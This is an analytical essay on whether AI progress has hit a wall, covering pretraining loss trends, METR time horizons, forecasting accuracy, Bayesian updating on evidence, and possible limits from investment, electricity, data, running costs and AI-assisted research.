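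GPT-4.5 was the exception. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so a larger training run could still produce a better base model in early 2025. But OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

The scaling laws help explain why. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss fell roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and the next 11% reduction requires ten times as much again. OpenAI's obstacle was therefore partly cost. It could have kept making larger base models with its existing methods, but it found a cheaper way to improve its products.

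The leaks seem to have been less accurate about Anthropic. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Raschka said throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely boring and had not plateaued, so he was closer to the truth about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

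Newport's expectations for post-training proved much less accurate than his account of pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). o3's score was almost as high as GPT-5's. GPT-5's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting text, but by METR's estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was about 34 times as long as GPT-4's.

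AI progress sped up while people were claiming it had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best description was one straight line for models without reasoning training and another, two to three times as steep, for models with it. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, comes from a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers had been training them for.

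Newport was right that the new gains were more focused than the old ones. Epoch AI warns that its three faster measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But the gains were much larger than he expected, and within about a year models were finishing day-long software tasks.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

OpenAI's pretraining progress was nearly flat until early 2026, then sped up. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the company's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. It fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. On the fitted lines, the loss fell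 by 0.12 in the nine months after the change, more than in the roughly four years before it.

The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR gets ratios from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, and the steeper line covers less than a year of releases. But even a fourfold speed-up would be surprising. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed.

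The least dramatic explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could also use a large stock of chips that earlier training runs had left idle. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. A very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more. gw does not claim to have proved any of this, but thinks this explanation should be the default until someone offers a better one.

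If gw is right, the recent pace is partly due to OpenAI catching up on a backlog of ideas and chips. Once the backlog is used up, the pace should fall back towards the average since 2022. Over that whole period, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one.

AI itself may also be speeding up the research, in which case the pace could hold or increase. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers research and development (R&D) at only one company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, although the growth rate of its training compute had not doubled. METR guessed that AI was the main reason, but thought that other factors probably contributed in late 2025.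 Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version, saying that it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The blogger nostalgebraist explains the same speed-up differently. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with causing the first change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The second might have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, much as CFG had expected companies to master the new methods at different times.

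Reinforcement learning may well explain Anthropic's finished models, but it can't explain the bend in OpenAI's loss, because it doesn't affect that loss. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. If help from AI were the main cause of these speedups, we would expect a clear break at Anthropic, where METR thinks AI has already sped up research a great deal. But the break was sharper at OpenAI, which had more catching up to do.

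Delayed research and larger training runs probably account for most of the change at OpenAI. Anthropic saw a smaller change, so the two companies may also share a cause, and AI assistance is an obvious candidate. Pachocki expects AI assistance to increase, and Lorica reports that he thinks it could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

### Could the break be an artefact?

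The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the paper on the Lindy effect, has suggested that OpenAI's curve may owe its shape to how the company measured it. OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Developers have been training newer models on more code, so those models might have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. He then used loss and release date to predict each finished model's capability score. The results were about the same whichever kind of text he used, but OpenAI's own models could still be different.

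Another possible problem is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer produces tokens that are 5% longer, each is harder to predict, and an equally good model will have a loss about 5% higher. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether its figures correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o's base model was better than its loss suggests, and OpenAI's pretraining improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the graph suggests. The speed-up in 2026 would then be smaller than sevenfold, but the earlier switch could not have caused the fall in loss that year.

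OpenAI also acknowledges that its code sample is small. Mowshowitz writes in Don't Worry About the Vase that the speed-up could be an artefact, but he doubts it. Anthropic's data now make an artefact less likely, because the company used different text and its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The evidence that OpenAI's progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much.

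### Why do benchmark scores show no break?

Finished models have not suddenly begun improving several times faster, as one might expect if base models had, at least on the two indices that METR checked. These were the ECI and its own METR Capability Index, both of which combine many tests. In a research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because a finished model's score depends both on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses a long output, for instance to reason through a problem and correct itself. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

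On this account, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by using long outputs better, while their base models did not improve, and in 2026 the base models contributed more. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, at Anthropic, found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ability while hardly changing the loss, which fits the first part of this account. Ivanov's results also suggest that both factors matter. Among open-weight models with the same loss, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall.

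The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the data were in, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. It also seems to require that gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time base models began improving faster. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reasoning to base models. Alternatively, a lower loss on OpenAI's code may matter less for these tests than one would expect.

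### How accurate have forecasts been?

Claims about a wall are usually too vague to score. Forecasting contests are more useful because people commit themselves to numbers in advance.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. Their median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%, but Minerva scored 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and even that had seemed fast to Steinhardt. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only by about ten percentage points. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%.

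The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high school students. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

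The institute later scored the participants' forecasts on four AI benchmarks, including MATH and the olympiad. Superforecasters had on average given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. People who were very good at forecasting politics and economics had consistently underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single surprise.

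Others have expected too much of AI. Marcus began his 2022 essay with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, imagined AI taking over AI research in 2027. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score that summer was about 75%. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked their predictions in early 2026, they found that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development they expected two years after publication would take about three. Their review covered only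 2025, so it did not include the rapid advances of 2026.

The forecasts that were too low were mostly about tests with definite answers, which developers can train models on directly. The forecasts that were too high were more often about systems that must be reliable or that replace workers, although *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about a test. A good record of predicting test scores therefore doesn't help much in predicting when AI will transform a profession.

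### How much does this record prove?

Every claim since 2022 that AI as a whole had hit a wall has been wrong so far, as any such claim would be in years without a plateau. The reports about Orion, the disappointment with GPT-4.5 and Newport's article were all responses to the same slowdown in OpenAI's pretraining, so together with Marcus's essay they count as perhaps two failed predictions.

People who collect failed predictions also tend to choose those that support their side. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Those who doubted this were right, but they don't appear in lists of mistaken sceptics.

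The two contests are better evidence because their organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. But they picked well-known tests that AI was doing badly on at the time, which were the tests developers were most likely to work on next.

People who said in 2024 and 2025 that AI had hit a wall were right that one stage of training had slowed, but wrong to infer that AI would stop improving much. They underestimated how far another stage could make up for the slowdown, and the slow stage later recovered too. When someone next reports a wall, it will be worth asking which part of AI development has slowed and what could make up for it.

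Nobody could have been sure that a replacement would come. Without reasoning training, the best models of 2025 might have been little better than GPT-4.5, and Newport's forecast would have looked sound until OpenAI's pretraining recovered in early 2026.

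## Which measurements should change expectations about the next few years?

A disappointing model release is evidence of a plateau, but it is weaker evidence if such releases are also common while AI is still improving. OpenAI disappointed many of its users twice in 2025, even though its models were improving faster that year than before. Some test results are also weak evidence, because they would look much the same whether or not progress had stopped.

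### How far should one observation move a belief?

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has reached a plateau. They think the next major release has an 80% chance of disappointing if AI has plateaued, and a 30% chance if growth is continuing. If the release disappoints, the likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds of a plateau by this ratio. Odds of 3 to 7 become 8 to 7, so their belief in a plateau should rise from 30% to 53%.

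On the same assumptions, a good release has a probability of 0.2 under a plateau and 0.7 under continued growth, so it should lower the estimated probability of a plateau to 11%. Someone who counts bad releases as evidence of a plateau but ignores good ones will end up believing in a plateau even if capabilities keep growing.

The figure of 0.3 is the easiest to get wrong. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed people while AI was improving quickly, so perhaps half of all major releases would disappoint even under continued growth. If so, the same bad release raises the belief only to 41%.

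Now suppose this person reads five articles about the release. Journalists will write about a disappointing release whether or not AI has stopped improving, so the later articles are about equally likely under both hypotheses. Their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and they should change the odds almost not at all. If this person mistakenly multiplied the odds by 2.7 for each article, they would become 98% sure of a plateau. An article that reported a new measurement should change the odds somewhat, though less than a measurement of a different company's model would.

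### A forecaster who named his test

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI might improve very fast that year. In August, he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that this could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that month. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning he judged what he had seen to be about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not.

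He made these changes even though progress was faster than usual. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But the hypothesis he was testing predicted even faster progress, and a single jump when o3 came out might explain much of the gain.

The same results also made Greenblatt more confident that fairly fast progress would last, and less inclined to think that AI had neared its ceiling soon after GPT-4. He had considered the possibility of steady progress, which predicted the results better than either an explosion or a plateau did. Someone who considered only those last two could easily have counted GPT-5 as evidence for a plateau.

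His new forecast proved too slow. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have put a 40-hour horizon around July 2027. METR reported horizons of about that length in November 2026, though on a different set of tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative.

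### How much can a time horizon tell us?

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model with a "12-hour horizon" may fail one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour.

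The exact length of a horizon is very uncertain. After METR's January revision (METR 2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) found in March that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and that the times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

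The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more successes on very long tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

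The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's task times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles, but their doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

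Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January revision, had reported the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

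Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a "work week" is a rough figure. METR also included a few tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked the models to design tests for its own researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

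But the models' judgment is improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a useful doubling time for judgment.

### The ECI and the speed-up at Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, so it covers a wider range of tasks than METR's software tests. It statistically estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty jointly, much as examiners do when students take different exams. A high score on a hard benchmark therefore raises a model's rating more than the same score on an easy one.

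The points on such an index have no natural meaning, so GPT-5.4 Pro's lead of about 8.6 points over GPT-5 doesn't correspond to any particular number of hours or jobs. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in April was mostly in programming and mathematics, so a slowdown on the ECI would be good evidence that AI was improving more slowly at the things developers can easily test, but weaker evidence about everything else.

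METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate how much faster the company was progressing. It received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. It gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and even the bottom of that range means that progress was speeding up.

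This result concerns one company and what METR calls "well specified tasks". It also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from another of Anthropic's indicators. The two figures are close, but they shouldn't count as independent confirmations because both rely on Anthropic's records.

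METR thinks help from AI is the main cause. Capabilities depend on both computing power and research, so Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if only research has sped up, its pace must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. If research had been responsible for 60% of earlier progress, for example, it would now have to advance about 2.7 times as fast.

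Research depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed of research increases with the square root of labor. Making research 2.7 times as fast would then take about seven times as much labor. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much because good ideas get harder to find. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

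That agreement is weaker than it looks, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra says that a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible. Anyone who doubts that AI makes researchers ten times as productive has reason to suspect that something else caused part of the speed-up.

Few outsiders expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. For people who shared that expectation, the report should have been substantial evidence against an approaching plateau. However, they would have had more reason to trust it if Anthropic had let METR publish all of its evidence.

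### Why a flat benchmark often means little

Suppose a model's score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), where *a* is its ability relative to the difficulty of the questions. If *a* starts at zero and rises by one each year, the scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain in score falls from 23 points to 3, even though the model's ability improves by the same amount each year.

Once scores are this high, they would be nearly flat whether or not progress had slowed, so flat scores are weak evidence of a slowdown. A stagnant test, on which the best models' scores bunch together well below the maximum, is much stronger evidence because a better model could still score clearly higher.

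METR's original tasks had the same problem by early 2026. Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of them that few were left to measure its limits, which is why its confidence interval was so wide. If METR had kept using these tasks, its graph would have become less and less useful for distinguishing a plateau from rapid progress.

### Success at real work

Measures of success at real work are harder to saturate and harder to train for than fixed tests. Naam compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use by their own staff. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% success horizon in real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons based on benchmarks are roughly six and nine hours for the same companies' models, or 41 and 33 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those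 in real work.

Critics have questioned the comparison. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR measurements. For the best model available on September 1, the estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success, although none of METR's original tasks took longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's models may also be well ahead of the others, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the work its staff give them than on METR's original tasks.

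Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for instance because an essential file is missing. If 15% of requests are like this, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. With a 12-hour 50% horizon and a *β* of 0.6, this would cut the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to seven.

The slow growth that Naam found is harder to explain by impossible tasks. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, and the gap roughly tripled, according to Faisal. If the share of impossible tasks and the value of *β* stay the same, impossible tasks shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Employees may have given better models messier work, or four months may be too short a period to judge. AI may also be improving more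 slowly at ordinary work than at tasks with checkable answers.

A short horizon in real work is a reason to expect less from today's models, but it is not evidence of a plateau, because a short horizon can still grow quickly. Much stronger evidence of a plateau would be that the horizon had stopped growing.

### What to look for

It helps to decide before the results arrive what would count as evidence, as Greenblatt did. Three observations should substantially raise belief in a plateau:

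- Over a whole year, the best models' time horizon less than doubles on a fixed set of tasks that still includes many they fail. At the recent pace it would grow tenfold, and even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months it would more than triple.
- Horizons in real work stay flat for a year at two or more leading companies, despite several new models. Employees keep bringing new problems, so a saturated test could not be the cause, and a single company's mistakes would not explain it.
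- Developers train models with much more computing power and new methods, but these do no better than earlier ones on a range of unsaturated tests. This would rule out the explanation that developers had simply stopped trying to build better models.

Four others should lower it:

- Researchers at METR begin to use AI-designed tests without major corrections. Judgment is one of the models' clearest weaknesses, and a plateau would probably leave it in place.
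- Horizons in real work double within six months at several companies. This would be direct evidence of improvement where AI now does worst compared with its test scores.
- Scores rise quickly on new tests in fields that developers have not targeted, using questions written after the models were trained. Neither practice on the test nor specialized training could easily produce such gains.
- Released models from several companies improve as fast as METR found Anthropic's internal ones to be improving. Outsiders could check this for themselves, and one company catching up on delayed work would not explain it.

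A flat year on METR's tasks can justify a large change of mind. If such a year has a probability of 0.7 under a plateau but only 0.05 under continued growth, it should raise someone's estimated probability of a plateau from 30% to 86%.

A single release belongs near the bottom of both lists. It may be weak because the company chose a cheaper model or a training run went wrong, or it may only look weak because a better model came out a few months earlier. A very good release can reflect one company's success with a method that others already use.

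Anecdotes deserve even less weight. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million sees it make an absurd mistake, there will be 100 stories to share, and a much better model could still produce dozens. Stories of impressive results are just as selective, because people rarely post the ordinary attempts that came before.

Share prices depend on how capable AI is, but also on interest rates, competition and investors' earlier expectations. A company's shares can fall while its models improve if rivals offer similar models for less. Even if a long fall did not reflect slower progress, it could help cause a slowdown by making it harder for developers to pay for larger training runs.

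## What could stop progress, and how long would a stop last?

The length of a plateau would depend on its cause. If developers ran out of money, they could start again when investors came back, and a shortage of power lines would end once somebody built more. If progress depended on discovering a new method, nobody could know in advance how long that would take. Most of these obstacles would slow AI progress without stopping it, because each affects only some of the things that progress depends on.

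### Investment

Spending on training can stop growing if investors lose confidence, even while existing products make money. Their confidence fell in autumn 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

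The technology critic Ed Zitron had predicted trouble in June. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) multiplies 190 gigawatts of planned data centers by $80–100 billion per gigawatt and gets $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct product is $15 trillion to $19 trillion, but developers won't build everything they have planned. Anthropic's obligations are a better reason for concern. By Zitron's count, it has promised suppliers of computing power about $375 billion, and to pay them it must meet its own projection of $174 billion in yearly revenue by 2029. If its sales fell well short, companies that had built data centers for it would lose money too.

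In March 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%. He counted it as a winter only if yearly worldwide investment in AI fell by at least half. Two winters in 70 years implies an 18% chance over a seven-year period. Grunewald went lower because he thought the earlier winters had come mainly from AI's failure to produce impressive results, which was no longer a problem. He also noted that self-driving cars had disappointed people for years without investors clearly pulling out. AI's results are far more impressive now than in 2023, but companies have also taken on much larger financial commitments, so 5% looks somewhat low.

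A fall of that size would set AI back only a little. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, halving it returns it to its level about seven months earlier. Losing further growth would matter more.

Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving by 49% a year, effective compute would grow only about 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 55% of the old pace, so gains that used to take two years would take about 3.6. But researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the overall pace would fall to 25% of what it was, and the same gains would take eight years.

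One developer's estimate is near the lower end of this range. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if American rules cut it off from the chips it uses in foreign data centers.

A crash in AI investment seems more likely to slow progress for a few years than to stop it for a decade. A longer stop is possible, since AI took more than a decade to regain investors' interest after the 1980s. But the chips would still exist after a crash, and developers with steady sales could probably rent them cheaply.

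### Chips and electricity

Even developers with enough money can run short of grid connections for their chips. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the 2025 figure, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency said slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth, and it did not expect companies to finish every project they had planned.

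Running all year, Zitron's 190 gigawatts of data centers alone would use about 1,660 terawatt-hours, far more than the agency expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030.

Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

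The agency's projection amounts to growth of about 16% a year, whereas training compute has grown fivefold. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference. Developers can also devote a larger share of their chips to their biggest training runs, but only until that share reaches 100%. So a shortage of electricity would probably slow the growth of training compute rather than stop it. The shortage would ease over several years as companies built power plants and factories, and the delays calculated above would apply in the meantime.

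### Training data

Stanford's AI100 project asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's November conclusion that scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, is running into limits on both. Constantin explains that the panel based this conclusion on a shortage of new, high-quality data and the cost of computing for frontier models. The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

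Text is in short supply because models trained with more compute need more of it. Under a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the best amount of text grows 2.2-fold a year and 11-fold in three years. If a model uses most of the roughly ten trillion tokens of good public text, its successor three years later would need more than 100 trillion.

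But the AI100 panel did not predict a plateau. It expected developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning, and Smith reports that it thought the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. The panel's finding also came out 12 days before OpenAI published figures showing that its base models had begun improving much faster in 2026. Those figures show that at least one leading developer has found a way around the limits for now, though not that text is plentiful. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel's report also considers why experts in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go, so the panel has reason to be cautious about predicting limits.

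If base models stopped improving, finished models would probably keep improving. In Ivanov's study of open-weight models, capability rose by 6.9 ECI points a year among models with equally good base models (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so progress would continue at about 52% of its usual pace (range 35% to 75%), and gains that usually take two years would take nearly four.

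This might not hold for the leading companies. They could move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which would make progress faster than the estimate. Progress could also be slower. Developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and there might be fewer new advances to copy if every company's base models stopped improving. Reinforcement learning might also run out of things to improve in an old base model.

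A data shortage would end at different times for different skills. In mathematics and programming, models can already practice without new human text, on problems whose answers a computer can check. For skills such as judging an argument, developers may need a more efficient way for models to learn. Such a way exists, since people learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a model reads, but we can't infer from this when anyone will find it.

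### The cost of running models

A model can improve by reasoning for longer, but each answer then costs more. In one early comparison, training a model to reason let it make good use of about 30 times as much output, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. Developers can't repeat that step very often, because a second 30-fold increase would make each answer cost 30 times as much, and a third would make it cost 900 times as much, unless running the model became cheaper.

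If recent progress came mainly from spending more on each answer, continuing it would soon become too expensive. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes that it did. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon. If cost and task length rise at the same rate, a model's cost stays the same relative to the wages of a person doing the task.

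Models are still far cheaper than people for some difficult work. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill in AI research, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. Even if its cost relative to theirs doubled every year, the model would remain cheaper for nearly five years.

Running costs are therefore unlikely to stop progress soon, but they could make the best results too expensive for most users, much as fuel costs did with Concorde flights. Better chips alone would take about eight and a half years to cut the cost of an answer 30-fold, though more efficient models would shorten that considerably.

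### Could AI overcome these limits by doing the research?

If AI found better algorithms fast enough, developers could keep making progress with less money, fewer chips or less data. The best evidence that AI has begun to do this is METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

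The size of the effect is less certain. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks this could mean that it underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If METR underestimated the earlier models, Anthropic's progress sped up less than it seemed.

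TasteVal directly tests one part of research, choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A model gets one of eight open-ended research problems and decides what to try, while a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results. Every model uses the same agent, so that better programming isn't mistaken for better judgment. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. If a model reaches that attempt's score with half the computing power, its multiplier is two.

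Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the same problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

Both trends can be true because extra computing power adds little late in an experiment. Suppose each doubling of compute raises an expert's score by two points. A model that scores two points higher than the expert at every level of compute needs only half as much compute to match the expert, and one that scores four points higher needs only a quarter. Small gains in score therefore greatly reduce the compute needed. This reduction matters most if chips are scarce, but the slower trend in final scores is a reason to doubt that models will soon discover things that human researchers would have missed. The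 test also gives models the problem to work on, and choosing a good problem is a large part of research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), writing in September before METR published its assessment, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that progress takes exponentially more resources as good ideas get harder to find. He calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

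A simple model shows what such a loop could do in a shortage. Let *g* be the rate of progress, *x* the rate that people, chips and money would produce without help from AI, and *r* the strength of the loop:

*g* = *x* + *rg*, so *g* = *x* / (1 − *r*)

The loop sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, and METR's figures suggest a higher value. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributes 0.72 out of 1.9, so *r* is about 0.38. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, *r* is about 0.23.

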